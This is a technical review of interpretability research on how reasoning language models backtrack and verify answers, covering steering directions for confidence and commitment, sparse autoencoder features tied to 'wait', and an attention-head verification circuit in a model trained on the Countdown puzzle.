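| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The researchers built the confidence direction without using any information about backtracking, yet it changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction, however, barely changed stated confidence. Its increases in stated confidence look larger relative to the confidence direction's only because many ratings were already close to 9 and had little room to rise.

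Logit lens results suggest why the transfer works only one way. In Olmo, the confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction corresponds to "However" and "But" at one end and the start of the tag that closes the reasoning trace at the other. The commitment direction may therefore act mainly on the choice of the next word, which would affect backtracking without lowering the model's rating. The effects at different layers fit this account. The confidence direction affected backtracking most in the middle layers and then faded, while the commitment direction stayed effective through to the last layers.

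The position of the intervention could also matter. To change stated confidence, Cheng and colleagues steered at the last token of the confidence prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma assesses an answer as soon as it is complete. If these models do the same, adding the commitment direction at the proposal, before the question about confidence, would better test whether it can influence the rating.

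Cheng and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations for the successful transfer. One was that the confidence prompt just retrieves the probability of a backtracking word. A direction built from that probability changed backtracking more than any other direction but had little effect on stated confidence. The other was that confidence rises through a trace, so the direction might represent only how far along the model is. Matching the high- and low-confidence groups by position removed 83% of the difference in position, but the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

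### Effects on whole traces

To test whether steering changes how a model reasons, and not just the probability of one word, Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from each of the 500 proposals while steering every new token. They measured steering strength, $\alpha$, relative to the average length of the activations at the steered layer, so $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Positive values push towards confidence. The changes in tokens and proposals below are for mid-trace proposals, and the changes in accuracy are for all 500.

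| Model | $\alpha$ | Tokens | Further proposals | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

Averaged over the three models, the push towards confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens and removed 4.2 proposals. The push towards doubt added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. In one Olmo trace on a competition problem, the unsteered model proposed 107 and immediately raised the possibility of a smaller answer. With steering at $\alpha = 0.5$, it proposed 107 and stopped.

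The changes in accuracy are small partly because of selection. The researchers tried several steering strengths on these test proposals and picked the best for each model while keeping accuracy close to its original level. The changes are also about as large as the noise, since sampling new continuations without steering changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.8 points.

A smaller analysis suggests that a stable average can hide opposite effects on right and wrong answers. It covers wrong proposals on questions for which the same model had reached the right answer at some point. Without steering, 16% of Olmo's continuations from these proposals ended with the right answer. Steering towards confidence reduced this to 11%, and steering towards doubt raised it to 18%. On questions where Olmo had a right answer but sometimes ended with a wrong one, steering towards confidence raised the share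 of continuations that stayed right from 93% to 96%. More confidence seems to make the model keep its current answer, whether or not it is right. The differences for Qwen were smaller, and each comparison had only 40 to 68 proposals per model.

In normal use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will fall. When Cheng and colleagues steered from the first token at $\alpha = 0.1$, traces became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although the confidence interval for that drop includes zero. Starting to steer only after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the average accuracy loss but roughly halved the reduction in length. The researchers suspect that confidence does the most harm early, when the model is still choosing an approach.

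### Other ways to control reflection

Several other methods build their directions from the text of the trace. In ReflCtrl, Yan and colleagues apply their reflection direction step by step to leave the rest of the reasoning intact. *From Emergence to Control* compares hidden states in reflective and non-reflective contexts, and reports both increasing and reducing reflection without further training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) steers a distilled model with a direction taken from its base model. Other researchers have proposed a critique vector for detecting errors and a "TrueThinking" direction for steps that affect the answer.

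*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) instead switches off individual attention heads by setting their output weights to zero. In a model trained with RL on a single task, removing 33 heads that attend to the previous token (5.7% of the model's heads) almost always disabled verification. Removing just three of these worked nearly as well. For comparison, the researchers also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

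The same intervention was less effective in a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. In most cases the model first marked a correct solution as wrong, then corrected itself. The distilled model apparently has other ways to verify a solution that still work after a few heads are removed. In the task-specific model's base model, removing the 33 heads again disabled verification, but removing the three had only a partial effect. This suggests that RL gave those three heads a larger role.

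*COMPASS* (2026) looks for attention heads that carry a direction separating a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. The direction can be read from several heads, but only a few of them change the generated answer when intervened on. The method steers those few heads to bring out reasoning in general, not backtracking specifically.

### From control to mechanism

Successful steering can look like proof that researchers have found the internal cause of backtracking. A vector that works in both directions seems especially convincing. But opposite effects are what we should expect from almost any small push. If $g$ is the gradient of the score for "Wait" with respect to the activation, then adding $\lambda u$ changes that score by approximately

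$$\lambda\, u \cdot g.$$

Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ reverses the sign of the change, so a random vector that makes "Wait" slightly more likely when added will make it slightly less likely when subtracted.

The size of the effect is more informative. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.014$ with any fixed direction, so a small random push should barely affect "Wait". But this estimate is unreliable for large pushes, and the vectors in these studies can be as long as a typical activation, so the control with random vectors still matters. Venhoff and colleagues compare steered traces with unsteered ones, and Cheng and colleagues add comparisons with rival directions, but neither group compares against random vectors.

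The rival directions are a useful control for stated confidence, which two of them barely changed, but a weaker one for backtracking, which all of them changed. The confidence and commitment directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers around the best steering site. Two almost unrelated directions can therefore produce similar changes in backtracking, so neither is the single direction that controls it. They may act through the same later component, or they may produce the same words by separate routes.

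Longer traces alone are poor evidence that steering has made a model reconsider, because steering too strongly can also lengthen them. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the commitment direction shortened Olmo's remaining traces by 334 tokens on average. At $\alpha = 0.75$, it lengthened them by about 20,500 tokens and cut accuracy by 68 points. The push was still towards stopping, but the model no longer produced coherent text, and most traces ran on without giving an answer. The confidence direction also failed at high strength in Qwen, where a push towards doubt at $\alpha = -0.5$ cut accuracy by 41 points.

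A vector could also raise the odds of "Wait" without making the model reconsider anything. This is a particular risk when researchers measure success by counting words. *From Emergence to Control* relies on a keyword list that matches almost nothing but "wait", and *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* counts matching output tokens but also uses a GPT-4o judge.

Cheng and colleagues found that steering can suppress backtracking words without ending the model's reasoning. They selected mid-trace proposals after which the model had written a backtracking word, and steered only the last token of each proposal. In Qwen, the strongest push towards confidence reduced the probability of a backtracking word from 83% to about 13%. But in most cases the model kept reasoning without the word, and the share of traces that finished within the next 128 tokens rose only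 from 7% to 22%.

Adding a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", had the reverse pattern. The probability of a backtracking word fell by only 14 points, but the share of traces that finished rose by 27 points. Both changes appeared in all three models. Part of the rise came from repeating the answer, since a neutral sentence also made the models finish more often.

Even so, a vector that works by changing words can affect reasoning, because what the model generates next depends on the text it has already produced. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained vectors for four base models without changing the original weights. On two mathematics benchmarks, the vectors matched and sometimes exceeded the accuracy of full fine-tuning. According to the logit lens, they consistently promoted groups of tokens that included logical connectors. Making a model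 more likely to write "therefore" or "wait" may lead it to do a calculation it would otherwise have skipped.

Models may also use these directions when nobody is steering them. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each activation extended along the confidence direction in unsteered traces. In Olmo and Qwen, this measure correlated with commitment at 0.49 and 0.64, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence ratings on the same proposals. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, its correlations were still 0.36 and 0.58, while the ratings were almost useless. This is better evidence than steering alone that the direction has a natural role, but the correlation could still reflect some other property that changes as the model approaches its final answer.

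In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the confidence direction had zero correlation with commitment, although adding it reduced backtracking more than in the other two models. It did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word, at −0.46. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether RL strengthens the link between confidence and commitment. Their own comparison can't show this because it includes only one distilled model, whose confidence direction came from grade-school mathematics, while the directions for the other two came from AIME. They also found that unsteered models sometimes stop with a phrase about how much time they have spent, so a model can commit to an answer without being confident in it.

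## Sparse features linked to the word "wait", and tests of what they detect

A steering vector for backtracking may mix doubt about an answer, a change of approach and the word "wait" itself. Sparse dictionaries offer a way to separate these parts, because researchers can examine and steer each feature individually. Several groups have used them to look for features behind backtracking, but researchers disagree about whether the features they found detect reconsideration or only the words that usually come with it.

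### How a crosscoder compares two models

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on the distilled model R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the residual stream after layer 15 of both and computes one list of 32,768 feature activations, $f_k$. It must then reconstruct both residual streams from that list. Each feature has two vectors for this purpose, $v_k^B$ for the base model and $v_k^R$ for the reasoning model. Training minimises

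$$L = \sum_{i \in \{B,R\}} \lVert \hat{a}^{(i)} - a^{(i)} \rVert^2 + \sum_k f_k \left( \lVert v_k^B \rVert + \lVert v_k^R \rVert \right),$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the activation in model $i$ and $\hat{a}^{(i)}$ is its reconstruction.

The second term penalises each active feature for the length of both its vectors. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the reasoning model's activations, its base vector adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. Researchers then compare the two lengths. A feature whose vectors had lengths of 1 in the reasoning model and 0.02 in the base model would count as specific to the reasoning model, while one with similar lengths would count as shared.

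The sorting misclassifies some features, and Troitskii and colleagues advise readers to take their results "with a grain of salt". The penalty can remove a slightly useful base vector, which makes a shared feature look new. The comparison also ignores direction, so a feature counts as shared even if its two vectors point in quite different directions.

### Ranking features by their effect on "wait"

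Troitskii and colleagues cut reasoning traces just before a "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of that word. Setting each feature to zero in turn would have required more than 32,000 runs per trace. They instead used the kind of approximation that Venhoff and colleagues had used to choose layers,

$$\hat{m}_k = f_k \left( v_k^R \cdot \nabla_a M \right),$$

where $M$ is the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings and $\nabla_a M$ describes how $M$ responds to small changes in the activation. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a dot product of 0.03 contributes about 0.06, or six percentage points. The researchers kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

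Troitskii and colleagues show only in a bar chart how many of these features are specific to the base model, specific to the reasoning model, or shared by both. Many features in both lists are shared, as are many in the whole dictionary. No feature in the list that promotes "wait" is specific to the base model. The suppressing list includes some that are, and it has more features specific to the reasoning model than the promoting list does. Troitskii and colleagues conclude that training allocated many features to suppressing "wait" as well as to producing it.

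It is puzzling that the suppressing list includes base-only features, because a feature's score is proportional to the length of its vector in the reasoning model, and that length should be close to zero for a base-only feature. Either the effects on that list are very small, or the classification of features as base-only is loose.

To see what the 100 features do, the researchers steered with each one in a single trace about finding three primes that add up to 100. They began at the token before the first "wait" and generated up to 200 tokens. They tried ten strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. A strength of 1 adds a vector with the same length as the activation.

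Adding a promoting feature often made the model write "wait" over and over, and subtracting it made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features simply help produce the word, and are unsure whether the features can trigger any particular pattern of reasoning. The suppressing features delayed the next "wait" and had more varied effects, such as making the model return to an earlier step, express uncertainty or move towards a conclusion. Several features made the model wrap up when steered in one direction and reason for longer when steered in the other.

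Some of these continuations look more like a breakdown than a style of reasoning. The example of uncertainty repeats "I don't know" in a loop, and the example of recalled knowledge drifts from prime numbers to a study about the U.S. government. The strength of the steering could explain this, since weaker steering badly disrupted Qwen 3 32B in the confidence experiments. Troitskii and colleagues did not compare their features with random vectors.

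Damaging a model can also produce text that resembles extra reflection. When Cheng, Lu and colleagues (*Thinking vs. NoThinking*, 2026) suppressed one of the most active SAE features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model wrote longer, more repetitive traces with more remarks about its own thinking.

Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They used a strength of 1.5 but steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole trace degraded it.

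| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | n/a | 81% | n/a |
| 188 | suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | suppresses | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | suppresses | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | promotes | 61% | +45% |

All four features lengthened the traces, including the three that suppress "wait". None clearly improved accuracy, since a gain of three points here means only three more problems solved. The feature that promotes "wait" lengthened the traces the most and lowered accuracy by 20 points.

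### Features chosen by vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, selected features that are active around certain words. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. To find these words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and looked for words much more common in the traces. They removed most words that are also common in books and chose ten from the rest by hand. The paper's extended version (2025) lists them: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

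Their measure, ReasonScore, is

$$\text{score}_i = p_i H_i^{0.7} - q_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $q_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. A feature with a share of 0.5% near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.4% if it is equally active around all ten, because $H_i$ is then 1. If it is active around only one, $H_i$ is 0 and it scores −0.1%. Selecting features by ReasonScore therefore excludes a feature that detects only "wait" and favours one that detects the whole family of words.

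The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered with each of these on MATH-500, then tested the nine with the best results, plus one that shortened traces, on three benchmarks. The largest gain came from a feature linked to uncertainty, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, a difference of four problems out of 30.

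Galichin and colleagues associate the gains with longer reasoning, but their results fit this poorly. The uncertainty feature slightly shortened traces on all three benchmarks, and the feature that lengthened traces most, by 20.5% on MATH-500, improved accuracy there by only 0.8 points. In one example, where the model counts the letter "r" in "strawberry", it lists the letters once and answers three without steering, but when steered it lists them repeatedly and wavers between two and three before giving the same answer.

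The baseline may also be wrong. The steered scores are majority votes over four answers. According to the paper, the unsteered scores are too, but the extended version reports the same unsteered accuracies (53.3%, 93.2% and 50.0%) as single-answer scores. If they are single-answer scores, voting alone could account for part of the gain.

Even a feature that only promotes these words could affect accuracy. In the extended version, banning the ten words from the reasoning trace cut accuracy on AIME from 53.3% to 20.0%, while banning ten words drawn at random from the traces cut it to 48.6% on average. The ten include "therefore" and "let me", so the ban covers much more than backtracking.

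Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained new SAEs on different combinations of model and text, and counted a feature as present if any feature in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They found none of the 46 when the base model read ordinary text, and 4% when it read reasoning traces. When the distilled model read reasoning traces, they found 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training. They conclude that most of these features emerge only after training on reasoning.

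The two methods define "shared" differently, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the many shared features in the crosscoder. If distillation rotated a feature's vector, the feature would still count as shared in the crosscoder, but it could fall below the similarity threshold of 0.7 and count as new. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that rotation could hide a match.

### Features chosen by their effect on the output

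A feature can be strongly active near "wait" without influencing what the model writes, so *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* selects features by their effect on the output. Its method, SAE-Steering, first applies the logit lens to each feature's vector to find the ten words that the feature most promotes. It keeps the feature only if at least two of those words are keywords for a reasoning strategy, which eliminates over 99% of the features. It then steers with each remaining feature on 50 competition problems, and GPT-4o judges whether the strategy becomes more evident.

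The researchers tested the method on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and on Qwen3-8B, which Qwen distilled from its larger models. The table shows the share of cases in which a majority of three judge models found more backtracking in the steered continuation than in an unsteered one.

| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of backtracking keywords | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
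| Difference of means | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| SAE-Steering | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

For backtracking, the sparse feature clearly beat the difference of means in two of the four tests and roughly matched it in the other two. For checking an answer by another method, it was ahead by at least 19 points in every test.

The researchers argue that their features do more than promote keywords, because raising the keywords' scores directly was much less effective. In one trace, raising these scores made the model write "another", but it kept testing values as before. When the sparse feature was used instead, the model began to look for another approach.

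However, the main experiments add the feature at the model's last layer. If the addition comes after that layer's computation, no attention or feed-forward layer follows it, and it can only change the probabilities of the next token. Any change in the reasoning would then come from the words the model had already written. The feature's advantage over raising the probabilities of a few listed words may come from adjusting the whole vocabulary consistently. In Qwen3-8B, features from layers after the 20th also gave good control, so the method doesn't depend on the last layer, but those tests don't separate a change in wording from a change in internal state either.

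Steering helped correct some wrong answers. The researchers took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, added "wait", and steered the continuation with a strategy chosen by a separately trained model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B corrected 33% of its wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 21% when "wait" was added without steering. On AIME 2025 it corrected 6% with steering and 1% without. The experiment used only traces with wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how often the same steering would turn a right answer wrong.

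### Why sparsity may favour words over reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that an SAE can easily pick out a recurring word and miss the reasoning around it. They suppose that an activation from a reasoning trace has two parts. The first is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", which has a fixed size $a$ and a fixed direction. The second is the reasoning content, which has overall size $b$, varies from trace to trace and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions.

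Many SAEs pay a penalty, $\lambda$, for each unit of feature activation. In this simplified setting, the best code reduces every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue is a single large component, so most of it survives. The content consists of many components of about $b/\sqrt{n}$ each, and most of them disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the content that remains is at most

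$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $n = 400$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The typical content component is 0.05, half the cut-off of 0.1, so $u = 2$ and at most 5.4% of the content's squared size survives. With 900 directions, at most 0.3% survives. Most of the content is lost even though the dictionary contains every direction needed for a perfect reconstruction. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

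The theorem assumes that the content has no stable direction of its own. That may be reasonable for everything a model works out in a trace, but it is less plausible for a state such as doubt about the current answer. Cheng and colleagues changed backtracking with a single direction taken from confidence ratings, which suggests that some of the relevant state is as compact as a word cue. Ma and colleagues present their model as a reason to run tests, not as a full description of how SAEs learn.

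### Inserting words and rewriting traces

For those tests, Ma and colleagues ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on reasoning traces than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking measure. Only one of the six models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained to reason at length. For that model they used an SAE from Galichin and colleagues but did not select features by ReasonScore.

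They first tested whether words alone could activate a feature. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning traces and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases through the passage, and classified the feature by the largest effect. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active.

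That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. If we count only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23% to 66%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the insertions had some effect on 77% of the features chosen with mathematics traces and a large effect on 46%. For features chosen with traces on general questions, the figures were 59% and 25%.

Features that passed the insertion test then went through a more flexible test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what a feature might detect, based on the passages that most activated it. It then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning traces to keep their meaning but should no longer activate it. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original traces. A paraphrase counted if it stayed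 below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way, and Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal statements of a problem, such as "We are given". Gemini found no genuine reasoning features in the additional configurations either. Its confidence was lowest for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematics traces, where it was high for 14 of the 20 rejections.

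This is a demanding standard. A feature fails if a capable model, given ten attempts and a view of the feature's activations, can find passages where it responds wrongly. Since nothing passed, the results don't show whether any SAE feature could pass, even one for a simple concept such as dogs. A feature could also respond to "wait" because the word is good evidence that the writer is reconsidering. Paraphrases are a more informative test because they remove the familiar words but keep the reasoning. A feature that barely activates on them is unlikely to represent the reasoning alone.

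Ma and colleagues also steered with three of the features in Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations in accuracy, but steering with one feature cut accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output.

### Detecting a state and controlling an output

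Ma and colleagues' results are most directly evidence against naming a feature after a kind of reasoning because it is more active on reasoning text. The same objection applies to the 46 features chosen by Galichin and colleagues, since ReasonScore is higher for features that are active around a set of ten words. But Ma and colleagues did not test those 46 features, and the score at least excludes features tied to a single word. Their tests also compared reasoning with ordinary text, not backtracking with other kinds of reasoning, so a feature active only when a model reconsiders a step might not have reached the top 100.

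Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could depend on many features together, or on features that respond to both a word and the reasoning around it. One response is to apply SAEs to longer stretches of text. Some researchers use small SAEs on whole sentences to sort reasoning behaviours, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs for chunks of text.

A feature can control a behaviour without detecting the state that normally causes it, so the criticism doesn't undermine the steering results. Features chosen by their effect on the output control behaviour more often. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* compared features from its initial logit-lens selection with an equal number chosen by ReasonScore. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61% of the logit-lens features could control a reasoning strategy, against 33% of the ReasonScore features, and in Qwen3-8B the figures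 were 52% and 27%. The comparison didn't test what the features detect, and Ma and colleagues tested only features chosen by contrastive methods.

Troitskii and colleagues averaged each feature's score over traces cut just before the first "wait", so a feature that only detected an earlier "wait" would have been inactive and scored zero. Something else must have activated the features they found, though it could have been another cue, such as "But" or the end of a sentence. The researchers did not try to activate the features with inserted words or silence them with paraphrases.

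A more direct test would be to change a single number in a trace, making the calculation wrong while leaving every cue word the same. If a feature promotes "wait" because the model has detected an error, it should become more active after the altered number.

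## A verification circuit in a small model trained on an arithmetic search task

Researchers learn more from changing one number in a trace when they know what the model should compare that number with. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a small model on a puzzle where this comparison is obvious. They then followed the check from the attention heads that gather the information to the words that give the verdict.

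### Countdown

In the Countdown puzzle, the model is given three or four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target, using each number only once. Researchers also use Countdown to study how training leads models to check their work and whether backtracking is worthwhile.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with three billion parameters, with RL alone, using the same kinds of reward as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their training settings include a learning rate for a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, so they apparently did not use DeepSeek's group comparison algorithm.

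RL often makes a model's outputs less varied, an effect known as mode collapse. This is usually a drawback, but here it made the traces easy to read. The trained model tries one combination per line and ends each line with a verdict in brackets. In the paper's main example, the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28.

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Correct result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
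| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

Because the format never changes, the researchers know at which token the model commits to a verdict. They can compare activations there across many attempts without a keyword list or a judge model. The format also limits what the study can explain, because the model verifies every attempt and moves on after a failure but doesn't normally stop partway through a calculation to reconsider it.

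The first line of the table contains a miscalculation, but the verdict is still right because neither −10 nor 6 is the target. In another of the paper's examples, a miscalculation leads the model to reject a correct solution. The numbers are 3, 87 and 38, and the target is 46. The model first tries 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but it calculates 113, writes "not 46" and moves on. Its check seems to compare the number it has written with the target, without testing the arithmetic.

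### Reading the verdict inside the model

The researchers first applied the logit lens to 300 samples, just before the verdict. When an attempt had reached the target, the last few layers promoted words such as "yes", "success" and "bingo". At layer 31 of 36, two spellings of "yes" had nearly all the probability. By the last layer, "this", the first word of "this works", had a probability of 0.98. When an attempt had failed, the lens showed "not" and Chinese phrases meaning "does not conform" and "incompatible". The words for success tended to be in English and those for failure in Chinese. The researchers note this pattern but don't explain it.

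They then trained a linear probe at each layer, using 327,680 activations, to predict whether an attempt had reached the target. They took the activations from the end of the calculation, where the next token is the opening bracket rather than the verdict. This rules out the simplest version of the problem Han and colleagues found, in which a probe detects the word about to appear. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. As with the earlier correctness probes, that figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of failed attempts.

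Adding the probe's direction to the activations in layers 24 to 36 changed the model's verdict in a few examples. In a puzzle with a target of 46, the steered model reached 52, wrote "Yes, we got it!" and gave that combination as its answer. The effect didn't always last. In a puzzle with a target of 74, the steered model wrote "Indeed" after reaching 52, but then repeated the calculation and looked for another combination. Lee and colleagues treat steering as a side experiment and don't report a success rate.

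The main use of the probe was to find the weights that put the verdict into words. A feed-forward layer in this model adds up a large set of fixed vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the incoming activation $x$:

$$\text{feedforward}(x) = \sum_j m_j v_j, \qquad m_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x).$$

Training sets $v_j$ and the weights $g_j$ and $u_j$, which determine how strongly the layer uses $v_j$. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and slightly negative for negative $z$.

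The researchers picked the 50 vectors in each layer most similar to the probe's "works" direction and the 50 most similar to its "not" direction. This gave 3,600 vectors, about 0.9% of the total. They checked which words each vector promotes. One vector in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly", and one in layer 30 promotes "correctly" and a Chinese word for "appropriate". Two vectors in layer 26 promote words for "failed", "not enough" and "lack", mostly in Chinese. Negating a vector often reverses its meaning. For example, the negative of the layer 30 vector promotes "wrong" and "incorrect". Most of the vectors with a readable meaning are in the second half of the model.

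### Heads that look back at the target

Some earlier component must compare the result with the target before these vectors can encode whether the attempt succeeded. The target is in the prompt, so an attention head could retrieve it from there. Lee and colleagues examined attempts that had reached the target and listed every head that gave at least 10% of its attention to the target's position in the prompt. They found 33 such heads out of 576, although an appendix gives the number as 25.

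These heads, which the paper calls "previous-token heads", attend to an earlier occurrence of the same number. Elsewhere, the name often refers to heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. All but one of the paper's heads are in layer 22 or earlier, and the "works" vectors are mostly in layers 18 to 36, so the heads are generally early enough to activate the vectors.

To estimate which heads do this most directly, the researchers computed a score from the weights alone:

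$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SiLU}(g_i H_A) \cdot (u_i H_A).$$

The matrix $H_A$ converts what head $A$ reads at the target into what the head adds to the residual stream, and $N$ is the number of "works" vectors included. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose $g_i H_A = (2, 0)$ and $u_i H_A = (1.5, 1)$. SiLU turns the first into $(1.76, 0)$, so this "works" vector contributes $1.76 \times 1.5 = 2.64$ to the sum. If the head's output had no effect on the vector's gate, $g_i H_A$ would be $(0, 0)$ and the contribution would be zero.

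The score ignores interactions between heads and how intervening layers change the signal, so it can help identify heads to test but can't show that they matter. The researchers ranked the heads by score and switched them off cumulatively, one at a time, until the model always failed to confirm its solutions. Switching off three heads was enough, numbers 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17.

### Switching parts of the model off

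The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and confirmed. The researchers switched off the chosen components at each verdict and let the model write 100 tokens in total. They counted how often it found a solution but failed to confirm it. The model sometimes rejected a solution and then gave it as the answer anyway, which they counted as a partial success for the intervention.

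| Switched off | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Works" vectors | 50 per layer in layers 18–36 | "this" becomes less likely but is still the top word |
| "Works" and "not" vectors | 100 per layer | Verification fails more often than with the "works" vectors alone |
| Heads attending to the target | 33 (5.7% of heads) | Verification almost always fails |
| Highest-scoring heads | 3 (0.5% of heads) | Verification almost always fails |

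Lee and colleagues' paper gives three different values for the first result. The probability of "this" always starts at 0.98, but after the intervention it is 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in the main figure and 0.51 in an appendix caption. The differences matter because the appendix gives "not" a probability of 0.49, which would make the verdict nearly a toss-up, while the main figure gives "not" only 0.03 and "yes" 0.31, so most of the lost probability goes to another positive word. The main figure's breakdown fits the paper's conclusion that these vectors do not fully explain verification.

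Removing the "not" vectors makes the model less likely to accept a correct solution, which the researchers trace to the SiLU function. When a "not" vector is inactive, its gate is slightly negative instead of zero (for example, $\text{SiLU}(-1)$ is about −0.27). If the other factor in the coefficient is positive, the layer adds a small negative multiple of a vector that means "failed", which nudges the model towards "successful". Switching off the "not" vectors removes this effect.

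With the three heads switched off, the model rejects solutions it has just found. In one example, the numbers were 11, 5 and 68 and the target was 62. The model correctly calculated 68 − 11 + 5 as 62, but its verdict began "not 62". It then tried and rejected the same combination again. Switching them off also reduced the activations of most of the leading "works" vectors to about zero or below, which supports the proposed path from heads to vectors to words.

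Switching off the selected vectors does less damage than switching off the heads, so the heads must also affect the verdict through other components, or by acting directly on the final prediction.

The results also suggest that "not" is the model's default. With the heads switched off, its predictions for a correct attempt closely resemble its normal predictions for a wrong one. The heads may therefore supply the evidence of a match that the model needs to write "this works". The test included only puzzles the model had solved, so it doesn't show whether the heads are also needed to reject wrong attempts.

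### The same test in two other models

Lee and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-3B before RL and in the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Neither model uses the fixed format by default, so they included five worked examples of it in the prompt. Both models could then solve Countdown puzzles in that format.

The three heads mattered less in the base model, and the researchers suggest that RL strengthened an existing mechanism. But these heads were the best set in the trained model, so a different small set might work equally well in the base model.

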